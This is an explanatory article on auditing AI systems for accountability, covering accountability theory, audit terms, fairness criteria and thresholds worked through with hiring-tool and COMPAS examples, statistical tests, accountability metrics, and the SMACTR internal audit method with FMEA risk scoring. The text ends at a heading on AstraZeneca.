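# Auditing AI systems for accountability: methods, the neglect of auditability, and the use of audit results

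## What is an AI audit, and how does it serve accountability?

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported result. Some companies audit the systems they build. Others hire an outside firm or face a regulator's inspection, and researchers and journalists sometimes test a system without asking permission.

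AI auditing takes much of its method from older kinds of auditing. The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which in Roman times meant an official examination of accounts given aloud. Modern financial auditing began with Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited accounts so that owners who did not run a company could check on those who did. Safety audits of workplaces, food and aircraft operations followed a similar logic. AI auditing is far younger, and research on it grew quickly only after 2014. One landmark, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), was the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported racial bias in the program, and similar incidents in other sectors strengthened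 the demand for audits.

What people usually hope to get from an audit is accountability, and that word needs fixing before the rest can make sense.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the term "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed using it more narrowly, for a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional body, an audit office or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

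Scholars have disputed whether the last condition belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate might be enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a penalty, even if it is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman without formal powers can still win redress, and because some forums reward good conduct.

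For example, a vendor might sell software that scores job applications, and an employer might interview the highest scorers. The employer is accountable to an equality regulator if the regulator can demand the records, question the employer and fine it. Publishing a web page about its commitment to fair recruitment does not make the employer accountable to anyone, because it chose what to disclose, no specific person or body can question it, and it faces no consequences if the page is wrong.

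An audit supplies only part of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causes and responsibility, formulating and applying standards of conduct, and having the means to punish breaches. Auditors establish facts and apply standards that somebody else has normally set. They may also struggle to say who is responsible. If the hiring tool passes too few women, the fault may lie in the vendor's training data, in the cut-off score that the employer chose, or in both. Bovens calls this difficulty in government "the problem of many hands".

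Auditors mostly cannot impose penalties either. Bovens observes that chambers of audit can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. He nevertheless counts audit offices as forums, because the consequences need not come from the body that asks the questions. An auditor of the hiring tool likewise contributes to accountability if the report reaches a regulator, or a board willing to withdraw the software, but does little more than provide information if the report goes in confidence to a vendor that is free to ignore it.

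Policy documents often use "accountability" in another sense. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, includes accountability in its AI principles. Its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains the term as an expectation that organisations will ensure their AI systems function properly and demonstrate that they do, for example by "conducting or allowing auditing where justified". It does not identify a forum or specify who decides when an audit is justified. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this sense accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an organisation, and the other accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. An organisation can sincerely profess the virtue even if no forum can hold it to account.

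### What an audit consists of

The standard vocabulary for audits comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence with, and they can come from a law, a published standard or the organisation's own policies. The auditee is the organisation, or the part of it, being audited. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion, and it indicates conformity or nonconformity.

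Suppose the employer's policy requires that, over any calendar year, the tool pass women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate at which it passes men. That is an audit criterion, a statement precise enough for evidence to show whether the employer meets it. The auditor checks the year's records and finds that 600 of 2,000 men passed (30 per cent) and 315 of 1,500 women passed (21 per cent). The women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, so the auditor reports a nonconformity. "The tool treats women fairly" would not work as a criterion, because two honest auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether it does.

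Auditors rarely see everything. ISO expects them to work from samples because their time and money are limited, and it ties the confidence that a conclusion deserves to how well they sampled. That confidence is called assurance, and readers of audit reports tend to assume more of it than the audit provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable AI models, uses the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that the auditor took on.

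### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People often use "audit" for activities that resemble one. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or its operator, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. They use "assessment" to cover both, and define an audit as an assessment that follows a systematic process and aims to give assurance.

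An engineer who runs the hiring tool on 10,000 old applications and reports how often its choices matched those of human recruiters has carried out a model evaluation. Even if the match rate is excellent, someone must still decide what rate would be good enough and check whether the old applications resemble the new ones before an auditor can use the result as evidence. The auditor might also verify a claim by the vendor, for instance that the software deletes applicants' names before scoring.

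In an impact assessment, the employer's staff consider whom the tool could affect and how badly before they buy it. They might consider groups such as people with career breaks or applicants writing in a second language. They then list the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. The assessment is partly a forecast, and it can be valuable without any pass-or-fail criteria. An auditor might later check whether the employer carried out the assessment that its policy requires and did what it had planned.

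A certificate states that a product or an organisation met certain requirements. Certifiers issue it based on an audit, but it leaves out most of what the auditor learned. An employer shown the vendor's certificate needs to know which requirements it covers, because a certificate for the vendor's management system concerns how the vendor runs its procedures and may include nothing about how the tool scores women. The employer also needs to know the certificate's date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

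Conformity assessment, a term from product law, is similar to certification. It checks that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Either the maker or an approved outside body carries it out, depending on the product. According to Verma and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems.

### Auditable is not the same as open

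Auditability means the features, records and access arrangements that allow someone to audit a system. For the hiring tool these might be a log of which version scored which applicant, a copy that the auditor can test, and a contract that gives the auditor the right to both. (What developers have to build and record is a large subject in itself.)

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability, which are easily confused with it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability concerns whether humans can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Auditability concerns whether independent evaluators can assess the system against set standards, and a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable.

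The vendor may have good reason to keep its scoring method secret from competitors and from applicants who would tailor their CVs to it. It can still give an auditor the logs, a test copy and interviews with its engineers under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues base much of their argument on this possibility. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and product laboratories under controlled terms. Several of Brundage's group work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have a stake in the conclusion, but the precedents they cite do exist.

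The vendor might instead publish its source code and a long technical description but keep no record of past scores or of the versions that produced them. Outsiders could then read how the tool works today but could not establish how it treated last spring's applicants. Published test results have a similar weakness. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about AI systems rarely lets outsiders determine the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

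Auditability partly overlaps with transparency. Verma and colleagues also adopt a definition under which auditability works by disclosing information to interested third parties, and they accept that both transparency and explainability improve audits. An auditor can count how many women a wholly opaque tool rejects, but will find it much harder to learn why. Auditability depends on the right information reaching the auditor, and publication is just one way of getting it there.

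### Kinds of audit

Audits differ first by who conducts them. In an internal audit, the vendor's own staff examine the tool. In an external audit, a body outside the auditee does. ISO divides external audits into second-party audits, conducted by an interested party such as the employer checking its supplier, and third-party audits, which include those by certifiers and regulators. This scheme developed around organisations that cooperate with their auditors, so uninvited investigations like ProPublica's fit it awkwardly, though they are also external.

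Internal auditors can get access to code, data and colleagues early, when changes are still easy to make. But outsiders trust their work less, partly because companies seldom share the results, as Verma and colleagues note. External auditors are more independent of the developer, but if they arrive after release, any harm they find may have been going on for months. A separate problem is how much their independence suffers when the company being audited pays them.

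Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. In an audit of outputs, the auditor feeds the system inputs and compares what comes out. The method comes from field experiments on discrimination. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers fictitious résumés that were similar except for the name, and found that white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. An auditor can test a hiring tool the same way, often without the vendor's help. An audit of governance examines how the organisation collects training data, who approves a new version, and what happens to complaints. This generally takes the organisation's cooperation, but it can uncover the cause of a bad result and show whether the organisation would notice a worse one.

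Each kind of audit can miss problems. The scores may look fair in a test while the employer ignores them or applies a different cut-off to each branch. A vendor with exemplary paperwork can sell a poor tool. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a check of one component as if it settled the risk of the whole. In most cases, the remedy is to do both kinds of audit and compare the results.

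Criteria also vary in origin. A technical criterion might require the tool to give an identical application the same score each time. A legal criterion comes from discrimination or data-protection law. An ethical criterion rests on a voluntary commitment, such as a promise that a person will read every application before the employer rejects it. In 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check its use of AI in drug development against the company's own published ethics principles. These categories overlap in practice, since an auditor checking whether the tool breaks discrimination law will usually have to measure its outputs first.

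### Making organisations auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in the 1990s that auditing does more than check what is already there. It is, in a phrase of his that Verma and colleagues quote, "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects auditors starts to produce what they can check. It writes down procedures, keeps document trails and invents numerical measures of its own performance, and after a while its staff manage by those measures.

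Much of the value of auditing comes from what organisations do to prepare for it. Our imaginary vendor kept no log of scores until an auditor was due to ask for one. Once the log exists, the employer can reconstruct a disputed rejection and an engineer can spot a faulty version, even if the audit never happens. Bovens makes a related point about accountability in general. Although forums judge conduct after the event, actors anticipate the judgement and adjust their conduct beforehand.

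The same adjustment creates a danger, because people improve what the auditor can see, and that may diverge from what mattered to anyone. A summary of Power's work held by the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives an example from the public sector. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies achieved their aims, but tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. Similarly, the hiring vendor might tune the tool until women pass at 80 per cent of the men's rate, while the tool still rejects capable people with gaps in their employment, a group that no audit criterion covers.

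In The Independent in 1994, Power accepted that rigorous audits are necessary, since fraud and waste flourish without outside oversight. But he argued that Britain had extended a narrow conception of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

Power (2000), reconsidering the thesis in *The audit society*, conceded that many of its claims needed more empirical support and that the "audit explosion" had yet to be shown to reach beyond the United Kingdom. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, a later work in the same line, offers a theoretical model in which keeping an audit trail gradually shapes the dispositions of the people who keep it. This helps to explain why auditing persists despite its critics, but a theoretical model cannot be used to estimate how often the damage outweighs the benefit. For AI, the argument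 is best taken as a reason to ask what an auditee could change to meet each criterion while treating people exactly as before.

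## How does a principle become something an auditor can test?

Fairness is a principle, and an auditor cannot test a principle as it stands. Someone first has to turn it into a requirement (the criterion), choose a quantity that shows how far the auditee meets it (the measure), fix the value at which the auditee fails (the threshold) and settle which records count (the evidence). Then the auditor can report a finding. A complete audit criterion already contains its measure and threshold, but it is worth taking them apart because different people often choose them. For the hiring tool, the steps might look like this:

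| Step | Hiring-tool example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Treat applicants fairly | Legislators, international bodies or the company's board |
| Criterion | The tool should not pass women at a markedly lower rate than men | A regulator or standards body, or the employer in its own policy |
| Measure | Women's pass rate divided by men's | Whoever writes the criterion, or the auditor if the criterion names no measure |
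| Threshold | At least 0.80 over a year | A regulator or the employer |
| Evidence | The tool's log, and applicants' answers about their sex | The employer supplies it; the auditor selects from it and checks it |
| Finding | The ratio was 0.70, a nonconformity | The auditor |

Most of these decisions come before the audit. An employer that writes its own policy also chooses the definition of fairness the auditor will use to judge it, so the auditor should report whose definition it was.

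### From principle to criterion

Anyone drafting a criterion for fairness has many meanings to choose from. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) reviewed 93 academic studies of AI auditing that were published before March 2022 and discussed ethical principles at some length. All but nine or ten dealt with fairness, and just over half with transparency. About 40 dealt with avoiding harm, and about as many with responsibility. Only 13 covered freedom or autonomy, and none covered environmental sustainability, dignity or solidarity.

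Most of the principles had no established definition. The review cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness alone. The most common division is between group fairness, which requires similar results for groups such as women and men, and individual fairness, which requires similar results for similar people. A hiring tool that passed 30 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, chosen by lottery, would satisfy group fairness but fail individual fairness, because two applicants with the same qualifications could get opposite answers.

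The studies often discussed accountability but, according to Laine and colleagues, rarely defined it. One definition they found is being answerable for a system and its potential impacts. Another is reporting how well the system performs for different demographic groups and working to close the gaps. A third, close to Bovens's definition, requires responsibility, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. An auditor using the second definition would ask the hiring vendor for a table of error rates, while one using the third would ask who can penalise the vendor. Both could publish a report on the vendor's "accountability" without examining any of the same documents.

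The review also sorts 31 definitions of fairness, bias, transparency and accountability. Twenty-two concern the process by which people build and run a system, and nine concern its results. Only two of those nine are technical, the type that leads straight to a calculation. The table counts distinct definitions, not how often researchers use them, so it doesn't show how many auditors calculate results. Laine and colleagues suggest that technical definitions of results may simply be less disputed. They also observe that audit research concentrates on bias partly because bias is suited to formal measurement. If they are right, researchers sometimes start from what they can measure and then look for the principle it serves.

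Some principles may never get their own criterion. Laine and colleagues describe beneficence, the promotion of well-being, as a general goal of auditing rather than something auditors check directly, and they say much the same of autonomy. Their sample leaves out the working papers of commercial audit firms, which may use tighter definitions, but a firm looking for a definition in the research literature would have found little agreement.

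### From criterion to measure

The result of a group fairness test can depend on which groups are compared. For example, the tool might screen 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and pass 30 in each of the first three groups but only 18 Black women. Women overall then pass at 24 per cent and men at 30 per cent, a ratio of 0.80. The rates for Black and white applicants are also 24 and 30 per cent. An employer with a threshold of 0.80 would meet it on both sex and race, although Black women pass at only 60 per cent of the rate of each other group.

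Gaps like this occur in real systems. In *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, Nandi (2025) describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. If the researchers had compared only women with men, they would have reported a smaller gap.

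A measure can also track the wrong thing. Nandi describes an algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra health support, but it judged need by the cost of their past care. Disadvantaged patients had often cost less because they could not get care, so the algorithm could turn away people who were severely ill. An auditor who checked its predictions against costs might have found nothing wrong. Checking them against illness would have exposed the problem, but illness records are harder to assemble than billing records.

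The hiring tool has a similar problem. The ratio of pass rates ignores who was qualified, so the tool could satisfy it by passing weak female candidates and rejecting strong ones. A better measure might be how often the tool rejects women and men who would have done the job well. But the employer never hired the people the tool rejected, so it has no record of their performance.

### When two reasonable measures conflict

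Even with good records, two sensible measures of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica compared error rates and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores more often than white defendants. The vendor compared predictive accuracy and replied that a high-risk score was about as likely to be correct for a Black defendant as for a white one.

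Each comparison matters to someone in the courtroom. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labelled dangerous anyway. A judge wants to know how reliable a high-risk score is and whether it is equally reliable for all defendants.

Both claims can be true together. The following figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
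| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk score and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High-risk score but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| High-risk scores that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffenders the score misses | 40% | 40% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly scored high-risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk score is correct 60 per cent of the time in both groups, as the vendor would want. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk score as those in group B. This happens because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members get high-risk scores. Since 40 per cent of these scores are wrong in either group, group A also has more wrong high-risk scores. Those errors are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend, 500 in group A compared with 800 in group B.

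The general relation takes one line. Call the base rate *p*, the share of reoffenders whom the score catches *s*, the share of high-risk scores that prove right *v*, and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged *f*. In a group of any size, correct flags are proportional to *sp* and wrong flags to *f*(1 − *p*), so *v* = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

*f* = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

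For group A that is 0.6 × 1 × 0.667, or 0.40. For group B it is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.667, or 0.10. If two groups share the same *s* and *v* but differ in *p*, their *f* must differ too. There is an escape if *v* equals 1, because a score that is never wrong about a high-risk defendant produces no wrong flags in either group. (A score that catches no reoffenders at all is another exception, but a useless one.)

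A designer can change which measure differs between the groups but cannot make all of them equal. Suppose the score flagged only 75 reoffenders and 50 others in group A. Of those flagged, 60 per cent would still reoffend, and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged would fall to 10 per cent, matching group B. But the score would then miss 85 per cent of group A's reoffenders, against 40 per cent of group B's. If instead a better score for group A still flagged 300 reoffenders but only 50 others, both error rates would match. A high-risk score would then be right 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so judges would have to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's group.

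So an auditor cannot settle a dispute like the one over COMPAS by collecting more data. Someone has to decide before the test which equality matters more for the use in question. Otherwise the vendor and its critics can each wait for the results and quote the measure that suits them. The decision about which equality to prioritize belongs with a legislature, a court or whoever answers publicly for the system. If the auditor has to make it because no one else has, the auditor should at least report the other measure as well.

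The evidence is also limited because court and police records show who was arrested again, not who offended again. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ more than the behaviour does, and neither ProPublica's comparison nor the vendor's would reveal this discrepancy.

### Where the threshold comes from

The best-known threshold for hiring tools is the American four-fifths rule. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection procedure works to a group's disadvantage. A ratio below four-fifths may not count if it rests on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant, while a higher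 ratio may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The rule is therefore a rough screen, not a definition of unlawful discrimination. New York City's law on automated hiring tools also uses the impact ratio.

The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans job discrimination. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact might apply to selection tools that use AI.

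In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department's summary of the objection was that employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

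Auditors still calculate the ratio the same way, but a result below 0.80 now has a different meaning. An auditor who writes that a tool "fails the four-fifths rule" needs to say which law, contract or company policy makes 0.80 binding on this employer.

The Justice Department's objection also has something in common with Power's point that people improve what an auditor can see, though the reasoning differs. However, a tool can disadvantage women without anyone intending it, and an auditor forbidden to look at outcomes would be unlikely to notice.

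### What the numbers allow an auditor to say

Suppose that over a year the tool passes 120 of 400 men (30 per cent) and 21 of 100 women (21 per cent). The impact ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. That is below the threshold of 0.80, but the ratio would have reached it exactly if three more women had passed.

A two-proportion test is the usual way to check whether chance could explain such a gap. It gives the probability, *p*, of a gap at least this large in either direction if the tool's underlying pass rate were the same for both sexes. Altogether, 141 of the 500 applicants passed, or 28.2 per cent. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of applicants to another, is the square root of 0.282 × 0.718 × (1/400 + 1/100), or about 0.050. Dividing the observed gap of 0.09 by 0.050 gives a *z* of about 1.8, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.07.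 Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05, so this one falls just short.

What the auditor can report depends on how the criterion is worded. If the employer's policy requires a ratio of at least 0.80 in each calendar year, the tool breached it regardless of statistical significance, because the policy concerns what happened that year. If the criterion is that the tool must not be biased against women, the auditor can report that women passed less often and that the numbers are too small to rule out chance, but not that the tool is fair. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of underlying values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.47 to 1.05, so the tool might be halving women's chances or slightly favouring them.

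With four times as many applicants at the same rates, the tool passes 480 of 1,600 men and 84 of 400 women. The ratio is still 0.70, but the standard error halves, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and *z* doubles to about 3.6. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand. The auditor can now say that chance is not a credible explanation and that women pass this tool less often than men.

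The confidence interval for the ratio now runs from about 0.57 to 0.86, so the auditor can be confident that women are at a disadvantage but less confident that the underlying ratio is below 0.80. The auditor also cannot tell from the test what caused the disadvantage, which might be a feature of the tool, a difference in qualifications or the way the employer advertised the post. A low ratio does not make the tool unlawful either. The National Law Review explains that the Guidelines include a framework for employers to show that a procedure with an adverse impact is related to the job.

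A very large employer can have the opposite problem. If the tool passes 30 per cent of 20,000 men and 27 per cent of 20,000 women, the ratio is a comfortable 0.90, but *z* is above 6, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. A significance test can't settle whether a gap of three percentage points matters in practice. In this example, it means that 600 fewer women than men pass.

Requiring statistical significance before reporting a problem is a policy choice too. With 400 male and 100 female applicants, an unbiased tool would still show a ratio below 0.80 for women in roughly one audit in ten, so an auditor who uses the ratio alone will sometimes flag a fair employer. If the auditor reports only significant differences, small employers will hardly ever fail, and the audits will miss cases that harm women who apply to them. The person who writes the criterion should make this choice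 openly, perhaps by requiring the auditor to pool several years of data when there are few applicants.

Everything so far assumes that the records are accurate. When three applicants make the difference between a pass and a failure, it matters how the employer counted people who withdrew, applied twice or declined to give their sex. Some employers will not have asked applicants their sex at all. Laine and colleagues note that restrictions on collecting sensitive personal data are the main privacy obstacle to auditing fairness. An auditor may then have to guess applicants' sex from their first names, and needs to disclose this when reporting the finding.

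The wording of a finding also affects how easily others can misrepresent it. HireVue, a company that sells hiring software, had an outside firm audit some of its assessments. Nandi reports that HireVue was then criticized for quoting the audit only in part and for misleading phrasing that suggested the audit had found its products free of bias. The full report was under a non-disclosure agreement. A finding that specifies its measure, groups, period and sample size is harder to exaggerate in this way than a general statement that the auditor found no evidence of bias.

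### Principles without a natural number

Human oversight has no obvious unit of measurement, but an auditor can test it with a process criterion, which states what people must do and what records they must leave. For the hiring tool, the criterion might be: "A trained recruiter reviews every rejection before the applicant receives it and has the authority to reverse it." The evidence would include training records, the permissions on the recruiter's account and a log of each review.

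Suppose the log shows that one recruiter approved 2,000 rejections last month and reversed none. The employer has met the criterion on paper. Either the tool was right every time or the recruiter was approving rejections without checking them, and the second is more likely if most files were open for only four seconds. With the employer's agreement, the auditor could place 50 strong applications in the queue marked as rejections and count how many the recruiter reverses. That count would give the auditor a measure of oversight, but someone would still have to decide how many reversals out of 50 are enough.

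Accountability is harder to define precisely. In 2019 guidelines quoted by Verma and colleagues, the expert group that advised the European Commission on trustworthy AI set out seven requirements, including accountability, human oversight, transparency and privacy. For accountability, the group called for "mechanisms" to ensure responsibility, gave auditability "a key role" and asked for "adequate and accessible redress". An auditor could not fail a company on that text without first deciding which mechanisms are sufficient and what makes redress adequate.

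In 2020 the same group issued the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist with which organisations assess their own systems. It brings the guidelines closer to practice, but the organisation both answers the questions and judges the answers. In 2022 Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues published capAI, a conformity assessment procedure that covers a system's whole life cycle. It takes its requirements from the Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act, which gives it a firmer legal basis than ALTAI but also makes it dated. The Act came into force only in August 2024, so a company that completed capAI before then had checked itself against a draft.

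Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, tried to do for accountability what others had done for fairness. They found that existing catalogues of AI metrics from the OECD and the American standards agency NIST had none for accountability. Drawing on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, they divided the subject into responsibility (who answers to whom), auditability (whether evidence supports the answers) and redressability (how the organisation puts harm right). Under these headings they listed 11 process metrics and the documents or system features that would show each one in place. ALTAI supplied material on staff training, reporting channels and fallback arrangements, and capAI on data quality, model records and audits before release. Five of the 11 give an idea of the whole:

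| Process metric | Evidence the catalogue names | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Position descriptions, contracts, procedure manuals | Whether the named person can stop a release |
| Training in responsible AI | Certificates | Whether staff work any differently afterwards |
| Data provenance | Records of sources and versions | Whether the records are complete |
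| Auditing | Audit reports, compliance certificates | Whether anyone acted on the findings |
| Incident reporting and response | Incident records, a reporting function for users | Whether an applicant ever got a wrong decision corrected |

The catalogue improves on the bare principle because an auditor can ask for a contract or an incident record and see whether it exists. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics allow only a yes or no answer and that they had not yet validated them empirically. They also list considerations about quality, such as whether audits are regular and independent, but set no thresholds for them.

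The selected metrics also fall short of the paper's own account of accountability, which resembles Bovens's. None of the 11 directly measures whether any authority can impose consequences. The two metrics for redress are incident reporting and built-in redundancy, meaning backup components and procedures. A backup keeps the hiring tool running when a server fails, but it doesn't help an applicant the tool wrongly rejected.

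A completed checklist is therefore limited evidence. If the company filled it in alone, it proves only that someone gave those answers on that date, which is still useful because the person who signed it can be confronted with it later. If an auditor has seen the documents, it also proves that they existed. It does not prove that staff follow the procedures or that the procedures work. Adding up the yeses makes the checklist less informative, because the total hides which item is missing. A vendor that scores 10 out of 11 might lack a training certificate, or it might have no way for anyone to report a wrong decision.

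A "no" is usually more informative than a "yes". If the vendor keeps no incident records, the auditor can report without further testing that the vendor has no reliable way to learn from complaints. If it does keep records, the auditor should examine them, for example by taking 25 complaints at random and counting how many received a reasoned reply within the promised time. This would take perhaps a day and would turn a yes-or-no item into a measure with a threshold.

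## How does an organisation audit its own AI system?

The vendor's own staff could take that sample of 25 complaints without negotiating access. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out the best-known method for an internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The method is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A team of employees works through the stages before launch, while the company can still change or drop the product, and checks the product against the company's own AI principles.

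The paper follows an invented consultancy, Company X, through audits for two invented clients. One runs photo booths and wants a smile detector to trigger the camera. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. Because the cases are hypothetical, they illustrate the method but don't provide evidence that it works.

### The five stages of SMACTR

During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, and they barely examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. At this point the photo booth seems harmless,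 with a disappointed customer as the worst outcome. A failure of the screening tool could lead to a child's death or the separation of a family.

In the mapping stage, the auditors mostly find out who built what. They map the people involved and the development process, read the records of earlier versions and interview the engineers. They also start a ranked list of possible failures. For the smile detector, they realise that the camera may not respond to people who smile differently, including some autistic customers and people from cultures where people pose formally for photographs.

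For artifact collection, the auditors write a checklist of documents the product team should already have produced. Two of these are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where the training data came from. Company X trains its smile detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The datasheet shows a fairly even split between women and men, but about 78 per cent of the people are 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors can make the product team write them or do it themselves. The second option is awkward because the auditors then rely on evidence they wrote.

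During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked highest. They show the smile detector images chosen to confuse it. They give the screening tool user profiles that vary in details correlated with race or income. They record the results and chart each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector works less well for under-represented groups, which puts Company X's fairness principle at risk.

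In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and write a summary report. They also write a plan with the engineers for fixing the problems they found. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct why the company made each decision. Company X might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off until a customer opts in, and it might cancel the screening tool.

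A company that adopts SMACTR has to decide for itself how close to equal a classifier's performance across groups must be. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask this question, but they give no figure. They also specify who writes the main documents but not who signs them. An unsigned plan is easy to forget, so the executive who approves the launch could sign the plan and the head of audit could sign the report. A named person would then have accepted whatever risk remains.

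### Ranking what could go wrong

The auditors rank possible failures with a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways each part of a product could fail, with the causes and consequences, and scores each failure to decide which to deal with first. Northwestern University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* gives the example of a baby monitor whose plastic housing might break because of a manufacturing defect and expose sharp edges. The failure gets 3 for severity and 1 for frequency, which are multiplied to give a score of 3, and the remedy is to inspect the housing before packaging.

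Many versions add a score for how hard the failure is to detect. Smartsheet's *FMEA Matrix Document Template* (2024) has columns for severity, occurrence and detection, and a "risk priority number", which teams normally get by multiplying the three. Applied to the photo booth, with invented scores from 1 to 10, the analysis might begin like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
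|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera never fires for some customers, because the model misses their smiles | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |
| An intruder copies the stored photographs | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| The camera fires when nobody is smiling | 2 | 7 | 2 | 28 |

The missed smiles rank first by a wide margin largely because they are hard to detect. The customer walks away, and the booth has no photograph showing that anything went wrong. A team that scored only severity and occurrence would still rank this failure first, but by a much smaller margin, with 30 points against 18 and 14.

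The numbers are less precise than they look. If one engineer rates an intrusion 4 for occurrence instead of 2, its total rises to 252 and it moves to the top of the ranking. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* recommends averaging the scores when two people choose adjacent categories. If their scores are further apart, everyone, not just a majority, has to agree on a score they can accept.

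Multiplying the scores can also hide a very severe failure. A failure scored 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others has the same overall score, 40, as one scored 2, 4 and 5. For the child abuse tool, the first might be a missed case in which a child dies. It makes sense to review every failure with a very high severity score, whatever its overall score. Who does the scoring also matters, since an autistic customer might give the missed smiles more than a 5.

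Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for ethical risks in large-scale AI products. A team using FMEA can only score the failures it has thought of, and the researchers warn that methods based on risk alone can miss the most profound effects of a new technology. They therefore add open-ended "what if" questions.

### What happened at AstraZeneca

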